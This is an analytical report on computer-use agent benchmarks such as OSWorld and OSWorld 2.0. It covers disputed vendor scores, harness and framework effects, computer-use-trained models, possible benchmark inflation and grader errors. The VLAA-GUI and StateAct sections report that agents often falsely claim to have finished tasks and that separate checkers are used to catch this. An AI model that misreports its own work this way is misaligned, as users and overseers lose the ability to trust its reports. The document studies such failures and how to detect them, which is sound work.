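On OSWorld 2.0, outside runs came close to the vendors' scores in two of the available comparisons. OpenAI reported a partial score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Snorkel AI measured 62.72%, according to Steel.dev. Anthropic reported 55.7% for Opus 4.8, and the benchmark's developers measured 54.8% when they let the model batch its actions. They measured 49.3% without batching, so only their batched run closely matches Anthropic's score.

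Opus 5's results are more confusing. Anthropic first reported a score of 70.57% and called this a success rate. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists the model at maximum effort twice, once with a success rate of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%, and once with a success rate of 31.43% and a partial score of 68.31%.

Anthropic's figure is almost certainly a partial score. The same system card lists Opus 4.8 at 55.7%, which agrees with the paper's partial score for that model and is far above its success rate of 20.6%. Anthropic's September retest of Opus 5, which gave a success rate of 39.6%, also supports this. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is also a partial score, but it covers only the offline tasks.

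The two leaderboard rows are harder to explain. Steel.dev attributes the lower one to Snorkel AI, which it describes as a co-author of the benchmark, and doesn't list the higher one. The leaderboard has no column for who ran a test, on which release, or how many times.

The other effort levels provide some clues, because Opus 5 appears twice at every level from low to max. For each level, the table below lists the row with the higher partial score first. The middle columns give the number of tasks that would produce that row's success rate in a single run, and its partial score if the missing tasks counted as zero.

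| Effort | Higher row: success, partial | Likely tasks finished | Partial score with missing tasks as zero | Lower row: success, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.81%, 59.09% | 19 of 101 | 55.3% | 22.32%, 54.89% |
| Medium | 33.01%, 64.85% | 34 of 103 | 61.8% | 25.33%, 60.49% |
| High | 36.89%, 68.92% | 38 of 103 | 65.7% | 28.98%, 63.79% |
| Xhigh | 33.33%, 73.11% | One third; total unclear | – | 30.21%, 67.67% |
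| Max | 44.33%, 77.67% | 43 of 97 | 69.8% | 31.43%, 68.31% |

Each of the five success rates in the higher rows equals a whole number of tasks divided by a total of 108 or slightly fewer. An arbitrary percentage would fit some total between 90 and 108 only about one time in five, so five matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The higher rows are probably single runs in which several tasks received no score and were left out of the average. Three of the five lower rows fit no such total, which suggests that Snorkel averaged more than one run.

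Counting the missing tasks as zero would bring the higher partial scores within two points of the lower ones at all four levels where the total is clear. How missing tasks were treated could therefore explain most of the gap in partial scores, assuming that both percentages in a row cover the same tasks and that Snorkel's runs didn't leave out a similar number.

Missing tasks explain the success rates less well. Even if those tasks counted as failures, the higher success rate at max effort would be eight points above Snorkel's. At medium and high effort, the gap would be about six points.

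A change in the tasks or graders might account for the rest. A faulty checkpoint takes only a few points off an agent's partial score on a task, but it can make a finished task count as a failure, so repairing such checkpoints should raise the success rate more than the partial score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a similar pattern. Steel.dev lists Meta's own results as a 32.0% success rate and a 66.9% partial score, while the leaderboard has 39.25% and 69.56%. Meta had already used the August release, though, so later repairs or a different harness would have to explain the difference.

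OpenAI quotes 70.2% for Opus 5 and says the benchmark's authors reproduced that result on the official leaderboard. But in an update dated 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Yutori noted that the leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June, a month before Opus 5 came out. The authors may have added the result on 3 September or given it to OpenAI directly.

The 70.2% is easier to reconcile with Snorkel's 68.31% than with the higher row's 77.67%. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score was about three points higher on the August offline set than in OpenAI's first report, and a similar gain for Opus 5 would raise Snorkel's figure to about 71%. The higher row's score would have to fall by more than seven points, though its missing tasks might account for most of that drop.

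The sources don't establish why the two rows differ. Snorkel's figures are safer to quote for now because we know who produced them and they are within about two points of Anthropic's original score. The 44.33% is the highest success rate on the leaderboard, but it probably covers only 97 tasks, and nobody has publicly explained how the tester obtained it.

A score isn't more reliable because another site repeats it. Epoch AI takes the success rates in its OSWorld 2.0 chart from the public leaderboard. Snorkel has no Claude or GPT model to promote, but it helped build the test. Steel.dev notes that reproductions done without the benchmark's authors are still rare.

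### When a competitor runs the test

A company announcing a model usually wants to show its rivals' scores beside its own. If a rival hasn't published one, the company has to run the rival's model itself or leave a gap. The results of such runs can be very poor.

Wizwand lists scores of 8.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 20.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It marks both as internal evaluations, which apparently means that whoever published the original table ran them. The table is probably from Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5, because Wizwand lists that model's 63.3% under the same month as the other two scores. But this is uncertain, because Wizwand marks Kimi's own score as external. Wizwand gives no step budget, prompt or tool format for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

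Steel's list of vendor results has no OSWorld-Verified score from OpenAI for GPT-5.2 or from Google for Gemini 3 Pro. The nearest comparison is GPT-5.4, for which OpenAI reported 75.0% in March 2026, a month after the date given for GPT-5.2's 8.6%. A 66-point improvement between two closely related models isn't credible as a measure of ability.

The 8.6% looks even stranger next to the scores of older models. In the maintainers' runs, OpenAI's o3 scored 9.1% with only 15 steps and 23.0% with 100. GPT-5 reached 53.6% at 50 steps, without any coding actions, inside a framework from UiPath, an automation company. That result shows that OpenAI's models of that generation could plan much of the work, but it isn't a fair estimate of what GPT-5.2 would score by itself, because a framework can help a model a great deal.

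Grounding, or locating items on the screen, is a likely cause. When researchers paired o3 with Jedi-7B, a small grounding model, its score with 100 steps rose from 23.0% to 51.0%. A general model that has to give exact pixels in an unfamiliar format may identify the right button and still miss it on nearly every click. If the competitor's harness and GPT-5.2 used different coordinate scales, for example, that would easily explain the score of 8.6%. The score would then be accurate for that combination of model and harness but give buyers almost no information about how GPT-5.2 performs in OpenAI's own tools.

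A harness can unintentionally disadvantage a rival's model. Anthropic found an example in *BenchCAD*, which tests models on writing code that draws mechanical parts. The original grader returned an error when a model produced a shape as one type of software object instead of another, even if the geometry was the same. Anthropic noticed the problem with GPT-5.5, which would have lost points for a difference in coding style, and corrected the grader. The benchmark's public code now includes the fix.

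The form of the input can matter as much. *OfficeQA Pro* is Databricks' set of questions about US Treasury documents. Databricks reported 57.9% for Claude Fable 5 when the model had to read the pages as images. Anthropic supplied extracted text and reported 67.1% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Because the inputs differed, the gap of about nine points doesn't mean that either company made a mistake.

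Companies can avoid most of these problems by quoting scores from someone with less at stake. Anthropic says it generally takes competitors' scores from their own reports or public leaderboards, and that it ran some of the tests itself. For OSWorld 2.0, the Opus 5 system card uses GPT-5.6 Sol's score from OpenAI's release post, while OpenAI used the benchmark developers' result for Opus 5. Both choices avoid testing a rival's model in an unsuitable harness, but a score copied from a rival's announcement also reflects the settings that rival chose.

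Copying scores also introduces errors. Steel once listed an OSWorld score of 66.7% for the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B without extended reasoning, but later found that the figure came from OSWorld-G, which tests only grounding. The model scored 31.6% on OSWorld tasks.

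## What do research frameworks and openly trained models achieve?

Third-party frameworks have raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on OSWorld-Verified from the 66.3% that Anthropic reported to as much as 76.3%. They add much less to newer Claude models, with Opus 4.7 gaining under one point over Anthropic's corrected score. Scores for models trained specifically for computer use rose from 34.8% for OpenCUA-32B in July 2025 to 80.4% for Holo3-35B in April 2026.

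Yutori's copy of the maintainers' workbook lists frameworks from companies, including Lenovo, UiPath, Simular and Pointer, as well as from universities. A company that sells an agent has as much interest in a high score as Anthropic does.

### Agent S3: ten attempts and a judge

Simular's Agent S3 drops the manager model that set subgoals for a worker model in its predecessor, Agent S2. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* that this change raised GPT-5's score from 48.8% to 57.9%. They argue that current models can plan a few steps ahead without help, and that a manager's subgoals can become outdated. Adding a coding agent raised the score to 62.6%. The finished framework needs about 35 model calls per task, compared with 74 for Agent S2.

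At each step, Agent S3's worker looks at a screenshot and either acts on the screen or calls the coding agent. The coding agent writes Python or shell commands, reads the output and tries again if something went wrong. It then returns a summary of what it changed, with a list of things to check on the screen.

Simular then added best-of-N, which runs the whole agent N times on copies of the same computer and has a judge choose one result to submit. Ten runs of up to 100 steps each are too much for a model to compare directly, so the framework condenses them into notes. For every action, a model receives the screenshots from before and after, with a marker where the pointer acted and an enlarged view of that spot, and writes down what changed. The judge gets these notes for all ten runs, plus the first and last screenshot of each, and answers a multiple-choice question about which run did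 the task best.

With GPT-5, ten rollouts and a judge scored 69.9%, up from an average of 62.6% for single rollouts. The paper gives enough detail to show where the 7.3 points came from. Let A be the share of tasks that all ten rollouts solved, M the share that some solved and others failed, and q the judge's success rate on the mixed tasks. Ignoring partial credit,

score = A + q × M.

Of the 361 tasks, 159 were mixed (M = 44.0%), meaning that some rollouts succeeded and others failed. Every rollout succeeded on about 35.4% of tasks (A). The judge picked a successful rollout on 78.4% of the mixed tasks. A random pick would have succeeded on about 62% of them, which is consistent with the single-rollout average of 62.6% across all tasks. The judge's advantage of about 17 points on the mixed tasks accounts for the whole gain over that average. A perfect judge would have reached 79.4%, because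 no rollout solved the remaining fifth of the tasks.

The judge has to compare the rollouts with each other. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had an adapted version of Online-Mind2Web's automatic judge score GPT-5 Mini's ten rollouts one at a time, which gave 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% average. Comparing the rollouts side by side gave 60.2%.

Some of the judge's errors came from the notes, which could miss a detail as small as a minus sign. In other cases, the judge chose a rollout in which the worker hadn't recognised the coding agent's changes and had overwritten them. It tended to choose these rollouts because they produced long descriptions of on-screen activity, while a rollout that finished the job with one script left little to describe.

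The workbook lists the ten-rollout entries with a limit of 100 steps, but that limit applies to each rollout, so the agent can take up to 1,000 steps per task. Best-of-N also requires a computer that can be copied, because ten attempts on a person's own desktop would interfere with each other. Copying doesn't help if the task is to send an email, because each attempt would send one.

### CoAct-1: a coordinator, a programmer and a screen operator

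Researchers at Salesforce, the University of Southern California and the University of Washington built CoAct-1 from three agents (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *CoAct-1*). A coordinator running on OpenAI's o3 reads the instruction and a screenshot, then gives one subtask to either a programmer or a screen operator. The programmer, running on the smaller o4-mini, writes and runs scripts for up to 20 rounds. The screen operator, running on OpenAI's computer-use-preview, clicks and types for up to 25 steps. Another model then briefly summarizes the work for the coordinator, which chooses the next subtask or stops. The programmer and operator start each subtask without the history of earlier ones, which keeps old details from interfering.

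Suppose the user wants every image in a set of nested folders resized and compressed into one archive. A person would need many clicks, any of which could go wrong, but the programmer can do it with one script. The screen operator would handle a setting that exists only in a program's menus.

CoAct-1 completed 60.8% of OSWorld's tasks in August 2025. It completed 35.7% with only its programmer agent and 50.7% with only its screen operator agent. Combining the two helped most in office programs, where the programmer alone scored 40.9%, the operator alone 43.5% and the two together 64.8%.

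Code therefore added about ten points, but the coordinator may have added more. OpenAI's computer-use-preview scores about 31% alone, but it scored almost 20 points higher in the test without the programmer, apparently because o3 was still planning the work. The choice of coordinator mattered a lot. With o4-mini as both coordinator and programmer, the full system scored only 43.4%.

### VLAA-GUI: checking before stopping

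Agents often report that they have finished when they haven't, or repeat an action that isn't working. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), from a group based mainly at UC Santa Cruz, presents a framework designed around these two failures.

Their main agent first turns the instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen when the task is done, then checks the list after every action. Once every condition seems to hold, a separate model call reviews the original instruction and the recent screenshots, and either accepts the result or explains what is missing.

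Another component, the Loop Breaker, detects repetition. If the agent tries the same action twice without any visible change, it must switch to another type of action, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click. If the same screen appears three times, the agent must change its whole approach. The agent can also run code, use a separate grounding model, and get a short tutorial from a search-enabled Gemini model.

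One OSWorld task is to change a presentation's slide numbers to red. The agent edited one master slide (the template that sets the look of other slides) and declared success, but the checker rejected the result because the number on the screen was still grey. The agent then learned from a tutorial that a presentation can have several master slides, and it found and edited another one. The checker rejected the result again because the agent hadn't saved the file, and accepted it after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

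The checks help less often than this example suggests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they reduced false claims of success from 105 to 91 across the 361 tasks. Of the tasks the agent still failed, 92% ended with a false claim. With Gemini 3 Flash and a 50-step limit, the completion checks lowered the score from 66.0% to 63.1%, perhaps because rejected attempts used up steps the agent needed.

### What does a framework add to the same model?

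This is clearest for Opus 4.5, because four developers submitted frameworks that use it. The table lists their entries in the maintainers' workbook alongside Anthropic's own result.

| System using Opus 4.5 | Developer | Coding actions | Rollouts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own test | Anthropic | Not given | 1 | 66.3% |
| Agent S3 | Simular | Yes | 1 | 66.0% |
| UiPath Screen Agent | UiPath | No | 1 | 67.1% |
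| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | Simular | Yes | 10 | 72.6% |
| HIPPO | Lenovo | Yes | 1 | 74.5% |
| VLAA-GUI | UC Santa Cruz and others | Yes | 1 | 76.3% |

Agent S3 and UiPath's framework produced no measurable gain with one rollout per task. GPT-5 generated half of the rollouts behind the 72.6% score and also judged them, so that score does not isolate the effect of best-of-N on Opus 4.5. In Simular's tests, Opus 4.5 alone scored 69.9% with four rollouts, so attempting each task several times raised the score by about four points.

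With one rollout, HIPPO gained eight points and VLAA-GUI gained ten. VLAA-GUI's entry uses the same grounding model as HIPPO, MAI-UI. With its usual grounding model, Seed 1.8, VLAA-GUI scored 74.9%, so the choice of grounding model accounts for 1.4 of its ten points. The 1.8-point difference between VLAA-GUI and HIPPO amounts to six or seven tasks, too few to show which is better.

These gains are probably smaller than they look. Anthropic measured Opus 4.5's 66.3% before it fixed bugs in its harness, and Steel's *OSWorld* leaderboard still listed that figure in October 2026. The fixes raised three later Claude models' scores by 4.8 to 6.0 points. If the bugs lowered Opus 4.5's score by about as much, its corrected score would be 71% or 72%, and VLAA-GUI's gain would be four or five points. A framework with its own code wouldn't have Anthropic's bugs, so some of the gain that looks like better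 planning may come from avoiding them.

The next table gives the highest framework score available for each of several models. Stronger models have less room to improve, so the last column shows the share of the model's failures that the framework removed. The starting scores are Anthropic's, except for o3, which the maintainers tested. The framework scores for o3 and Opus 4.6 come from the frameworks' developers.

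| Model | Alone | Framework | With framework | Gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 23.0% | Agent S3 | 61.1% | +38.1 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% (old harness) | VLAA-GUI | 76.3% | +10.0 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% (old harness) | VLAA-GUI | 77.5% | +4.8 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% (corrected) | Pointer | 81.5% | +3.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.8% (corrected) | Pointer | 83.6% | +0.8 | 5% |

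The gain shrinks as the models get stronger, even when measured as a share of the tasks they fail. The frameworks differ from row to row, which could account for some of this, but Pointer's two entries use the same framework and are both dated 21 May 2026. Opus 4.7 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 4.3 points in Anthropic's corrected scores, but by only 2.1 points when both run in Pointer.

With Sonnet 4.6, Pointer gains 9.4 points over the maintainers' score of 72.1%, but only 3.0 points over Anthropic's corrected score of 78.5%. The corrected score is the fairer baseline because it better estimates what the model can do in a working harness. Each Pointer score comes from a single run, which can easily be off by a point or more, so the 0.8-point gain for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

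A framework can also lower a strong model's score. VLAA-GUI scored 71.7% with Sonnet 4.6, slightly less than the 72.1% the maintainers got from the model alone and almost seven points less than Anthropic's corrected score. A stripped-down version with only the coding agent and the grounding model scored 69.2%. The planning, loop and search components therefore added 2.5 points, but to a harness that suited Claude less well than Anthropic's own tools. Han and colleagues point out that the 72.1% isn't a controlled comparison for this reason. Someone choosing a product still has to make that comparison, because Anthropic's tools are the obvious alternative.

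### Longer tasks leave more room

OSWorld-Verified may understate how much frameworks can help strong models, because its tasks are short and the models already complete most of them. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a framework from Salesforce on the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0.

StateAct's main agent uses code to work directly on the files and databases that hold the user's data. It never uses the screen itself, because a screenshot can leave out information it needs. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 looks the same whether it contains a formula or just the number. When a subtask needs the screen, the main agent passes it to a separate agent that can click, which happened in 28 of the 108 tasks. Before the run can end, another agent inspects the saved result. It sees only the user's instruction and the computer, so it can't be misled by the main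 agent's account of its own work. In one run, this check found that only 8 of 14 calendar events were in the calendar.

With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct raised the success rate from 20.6% to 26.9%, a gain of about seven tasks, and the partial score from 54.8% to 61.6%. The partial score fell to 51.3% when Yang and colleagues gave the main agent direct control of the screen and removed the separate clicking agent, and to 45.9% when they allowed only code. StateAct's final check caught missing or unsaved work but few wrong answers, and it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it.

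Salesforce's Hugging Face post about *StateAct* gives results for the same model on other benchmarks. Opus 4.8 gained only one point on OSWorld-Verified, from 80.9% to 81.9%, but nine on Windows Agent Arena and thirteen on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks. This suggests that OSWorld-Verified has little room left to measure improvement, and that strong models can still benefit from a framework on other benchmarks.

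However, a weak starting score can exaggerate such gains. Anthropic reported 83.4% for Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, which is higher than Salesforce's score with or without StateAct. On Windows Agent Arena, Salesforce measured 41.6% for Opus 4.8 alone and 50.6% with StateAct, but VLAA-GUI reached 61.0% with Gemini 3 Flash, a much lighter model. The harness Salesforce used to test Opus 4.8 alone on Windows Agent Arena was probably unsuitable.

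Opus 5, the next Claude model, also improved on Opus 4.8 by more than the framework did. Anthropic released it in the same month as the StateAct paper, and its success rate was 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run and 39.6% in Anthropic's later retest.

### Code, compute or tuning?

The results for Opus 4.5 don't support coding actions as the main cause of the frameworks' gains, although Epoch AI judged that scripts can do much of the work in almost half of OSWorld's tasks. UiPath's framework scored 67.1% without code, and Agent S3 scored 66.0% with it. Code added ten points to CoAct-1's score in 2025, when the screen operator was a model that failed most tasks. Newer Claude models make fewer mistakes on the screen, so they gain less from using code instead, at least on short tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, StateAct's results suggest that code still helps a lot.

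Extra compute clearly contributes to these scores. Best-of-N adds it openly by running several rollouts, at about $0.72 each with GPT-5. The extra compute in VLAA-GUI is less visible. Its Loop Breaker has a model review the recent actions after every step, so an entry with "100 steps" and one rollout can involve far more than 100 model calls. A fair comparison would give the plain model the same budget, perhaps as several rollouts with a judge. With four rollouts, Opus 4.5 reached 69.9%, roughly halfway between Agent S3's single-rollout score and HIPPO's score.

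Benchmark-specific tuning is harder to measure. OSWorld has no hidden tasks, so developers can run the public ones repeatedly and keep whatever scores best. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried eleven combinations of models on OSWorld and used the best pair for their ten-rollout entry. Song and colleagues tried three combinations for CoAct-1. The best beat the runner-up by two points despite having a weaker programmer, so its lead may well be luck. Such choices are normal in research, and each probably adds at most a point or two, but they all raise the score.

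Some of the methods also work on other tests, so tuning can't explain all of the gains. With GPT-5, using a judge to choose among three rollouts raised Agent S3's score from 50.2% to 56.6% on Windows Agent Arena and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld.

Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework with coding actions, scored 90.2% in a single run dated 25 July 2026. This is the highest score in the workbook, 4.2 points (about 15 tasks) above Claude Fable 5. It is also the hardest to explain, partly because the entry doesn't name the underlying model, so the framework's contribution is unknown. The agent failed 9.8% of the tasks, roughly the share that Epoch AI considers invalid. Either nearly all its failures were on invalid tasks, or it passed some of them. An agent can pass an invalid task by luck, or because its developer has learned what the faulty grader accepts.

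The *OSWorld* website says that recordings of verified runs are public and that developers must let the maintainers publish the agent's code, so outsiders can investigate the runs. Developers may keep access to the underlying model private.

Steel's list of published scores, updated on 11 October 2026, contains no higher score. It includes Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 82.0%, which Xiaomi measured itself without stating the step budget or number of runs. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI were using OSWorld 2.0 in their announcements, so there may be few new records on the older benchmark.

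### Models trained to use a computer

A framework leaves the model unchanged, but developers can also train a model on computer tasks until it needs little help from the surrounding software. The table shows the maintainers' results for four families of such models.

| Model | Developer | Main source of training | Score | Step budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI | Human demonstrations | 34.8% | 100 | July 2025 |
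| OpenCUA-72B | University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI | Human demonstrations | 45.0% | 100 | October 2025 |
| UI-TARS-2 | ByteDance | Practice in sandboxes | 53.1% | 100 | October 2025 |
| EvoCUA | Meituan | Generated tasks with automatic checks | 56.7% | 50 | January 2026 |
| Holo3-35B | H Company | Generated tasks and websites, plus human examples | 80.4% | 100 | April 2026 |

**OpenCUA** learned by imitation. People recorded themselves doing tasks on their own computers, and the researchers added written reasoning to the recordings before training on them. The project published its recording tool, dataset and models, which makes it the most open of the four. *OpenCUA* (2025) acknowledges that the dataset can grow only if people record more tasks, and that the annotators didn't always know the best way to do a task. The dataset also lacks recordings from people who were uncomfortable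 sharing their screens. The University of Hong Kong group behind OpenCUA also maintains OSWorld, though OpenCUA's modest scores give little reason to suspect favouritism.

**UI-TARS-2** learned largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance applied this to complete multi-step sessions, which suits computer use because an early mistake may show up only at the end. ByteDance also trained separate agents for different kinds of work and merged their parameters into one model.

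**EvoCUA** reduced the need for human data by generating tasks together with programs that check whether an agent has completed them, so developers can produce and grade many attempts automatically. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 46.1%, slightly more than OpenCUA's 72-billion-parameter model, so training quality mattered more than size. Most of the training was offline, using attempts collected earlier. *EvoCUA* (2026) attributes part of the remaining gap with commercial models to offline training, and reports early signs that online training, in which the model practises live, works better. *CUA-Master* (2026) cites a successor, EvoCUA-1.5, that uses online training.

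**Holo3** is built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, an open-weight general model. H Company first trained it on example sessions, some by people and many generated by software, and then used reinforcement learning. For part of the training, coding agents wrote entire imitation business websites, along with tasks and scripts to check them, according to H Company's *Holo3* (2026). The smaller version has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, which reduces the computing power needed to run it. Anyone may download it and use it commercially, while the 122-billion-parameter version is licensed only for research.

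The maintainers' 80.4% for the smaller Holo3 is the average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the runs were three or four points apart. H Company's information page for the model, *Holo3 35B A3B*, gives 77.8%, and the company reported 78.9% for the larger version. The maintainers' score is higher than both of the company's figures, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

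In April 2026, Holo3 was about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (78.5% on the corrected harness) and probably a little behind Opus 4.7 (82.8%), a strong result for a model of its size. H Company has since released Holo4, also with open weights, in two sizes.

### Could training on OSWorld-like tasks inflate the score?

OSWorld's tasks, starting files and graders are all public, so a developer could train a model on the tasks themselves. A high score would then show little more than memory. A less blatant way to gain an advantage is to train on similar tasks. For example, a developer could generate a thousand variants of the OSWorld task of filling in blank spreadsheet cells, with different numbers but the same Linux desktop and the same kind of grader. The model would learn a useful spreadsheet skill, but also where LibreOffice puts its buttons, how OSWorld words its instructions and what its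 graders tend to check. Those details are much less useful to someone with a Windows laptop and Excel.

Developers do train in such environments. Zhou and colleagues built lightweight copies of OSWorld's desktop for CUA-Lite, and their platform as a whole offers more than 30,000 automatically checked tasks for training and testing. Alibaba's *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes finding each model version's weak areas and adding training tasks there before the next round. This is a sensible way to train a model, but if a developer uses OSWorld results to find the weak areas, the benchmark begins to influence the training.

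In October 2025, AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported that OSAgent scored 76.3% on OSWorld, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at 61.4%. Steel notes that the company trained OSAgent with reinforcement learning on OSWorld's virtual machines, so the agent practised in the same environment in which it was tested. This doesn't establish that it trained on the test tasks. The maintainers' August 2026 workbook doesn't include the result.

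Some models fall behind their rivals on a different test, as we would expect if training had inflated their OSWorld scores. On OSWorld-Verified, the maintainers recorded 75.2% for MiniMax M3, 73.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 73.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OSWorld 2.0, Sonnet 4.6 has a partial score of 41.5%, while Yutori lists the other three at about 22%.

This suggests inflation, but there are other possible explanations. Sonnet 4.6 was probably already the strongest of the four, since its score of 72.1% was about six points too low. OSWorld 2.0 also requires hundreds of steps, and a model that does well on short tasks may lose track of a long one.

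Salesforce's own 31-billion-parameter model, SFR-CUA, supports the second explanation. By itself it scored 66.9% on OSWorld-Verified but only 7.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Inside StateAct, which splits a long job into short ones, it scored 43.2% on OSWorld 2.0 (presumably a partial score). It evidently had many of the necessary skills, rather than having just learned the older test, but couldn't keep applying them over a long session.

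UI-TARS-2's results are also evidence against inflation in its OSWorld score. It trails Agent S3 with GPT-5 by 9.5 points on OSWorld, but on Windows Agent Arena, with 50 steps, it scored 50.6% and Agent S3 scored 49.0%. If ByteDance had mainly trained UI-TARS-2 to use OSWorld's Linux desktop, it should have fallen further behind on Windows. ByteDance may have trained it on Windows too, but buyers want a model with that broader training.

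As evidence that Holo3's skills transfer, H Company reports that Holo3 beats its competitors on the single-application tasks in a set of 486 business tasks. H Company designed both the tasks and the training, so this is not an independent check. A better check would be to change the filenames, figures and wording in OSWorld's existing tasks, then test Holo3 and Claude on both versions. If Holo3 lost many more points than Claude on the altered tasks, its 80.4% would be partly due to familiarity with the originals.

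## How often do the graders get it wrong?

In two studies published in 2026, researchers rechecked runs that OSWorld-Verified's graders had marked as failures and judged 18% of those marks wrong in one study and 21% in the other. A false failure is a fail mark given when the agent had done the task or the task was impossible as set up, and it makes the score too low. Much less is known about false successes, which make the score too high by passing work that doesn't meet the instruction. The one group that looked for them on OSWorld-Verified found none.

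### 150 failures, checked again

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 150 public recordings of failed runs. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified, 24 from WorkArena (office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow) and 23 each from the web benchmarks WebArena, VisualWebArena and AssistantBench. Each recording included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

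GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently reviewed all 150 recordings. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every one the models disagreed on. For the other 46, the researchers accepted the models' shared answer.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 failing grades (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader marked it as failed. In the other seven cases (4.7%), the task was broken. Another five recordings didn't contain enough evidence to decide.

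One WebArena task asked which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the grader failed it. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from Google. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage, but the folder where Linux lists batteries was empty on the virtual machine.

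The 15.3% figure depends a good deal on who judges the recordings. On the 104 recordings that everyone reviewed, the Claude model judged 7.7% of the failure grades to be wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% to be wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% to be wrong.

Dong and colleagues sampled only runs graded as failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often graders pass bad work. It therefore doesn't establish that the published scores are too low overall.

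### What would this do to a score of 85%?

Suppose 15.3% of failures were also wrong for an agent that scores 85%, as Claude Fable 5 did in Anthropic's test. If S is the published score and e is the share of failures that are wrong, the corrected score is

S + e × (1 − S) = 0.85 + 0.153 × 0.15 ≈ 0.873.

The gain of 2.3 points is about twice the gap between Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max. At the ends of the 95% interval, the gain would be 1.6 or 3.3 points. This formula generously counts broken tasks as successes, although the agent didn't complete them. Excluding them from the total instead gives 87.2%, so the choice hardly matters.

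The calculation is only an illustration. Most of the 150 recordings came from web and office benchmarks with different graders. For OSWorld-Verified alone, Dong and colleagues found that 10 of 57 recorded failures (17.5%) were wrong: eight were correct solutions that had been rejected, and two were broken tasks. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. They also warn against treating the figures for single benchmarks as calibrated estimates. The biggest problem is that the share of failures that aren't the agent's fault probably changes as agents improve.

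In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), Cui, Huang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 361 tasks with a limit of 50 steps, and it scored 55.9%. Two researchers then examined its roughly 159 failures. One found 37 that should have been graded as successes, and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, which is 21% of the failures. Counting those 34 as successes would raise the score to about 65%.

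Cui and colleagues also tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker model that scored 22.4%. Their published accuracy figures imply that 20 to 30 of its 280 failures, or roughly 9%, were false. The difference makes sense because a faulty grader doesn't lower an agent's score on a task the agent can't do anyway. As agents improve, they have fewer genuine failures, so false ones make up a larger share of the total.

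If the graders that wrongly rejected 34 of Sonnet 4.5's solutions also wrongly rejected Fable 5's, 34 of Fable 5's roughly 54 failures would be grading errors, and its true success rate would be about 94%. That estimate is probably too high, because a stronger model may be better at guessing what a grader will accept, and the maintainers keep repairing tasks. But the 2.3-point correction could easily be too small.

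### Why do graders reject good work?

Some of the 34 cases are plain oversights. One task was to identify a photo of Mount Hua in China and rename the file after the mountain. Sonnet 4.5 named it "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the grader's list of accepted names, although "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg" were.

Other cases are debatable. Sonnet 4.5 was asked to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It put the new column in D, but the grader checked only C. Both reviewers sided with the agent because the instruction didn't name a column, though someone who wanted a table without a gap might disagree.

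Epoch AI found many such ambiguities when it reviewed OSWorld after the July 2025 repair. One reviewer examined every task and another checked a random sample. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. One reviewer thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer. Epoch AI was surprised by how often working out the instruction was by far the hardest part of a task, which means an agent can fail even if it operates the software perfectly.

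Epoch AI considers a tenth of the tasks invalid. In one, the agent has to calculate a median price from a table. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the agent has to look for hire cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The grader also requires noon as the time on both days, which isn't in the instruction. A third refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that Epoch AI couldn't identify.

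### The Chrome tasks that broke

Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section and found that changes to websites had broken 13 of them (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025). Many of the graders located information on a page with selectors, which identify an element by its label or position in the page's code. If the site's owner reorganises the page, the selector finds nothing or the wrong element, and the grader fails the agent even when it has the right page open.

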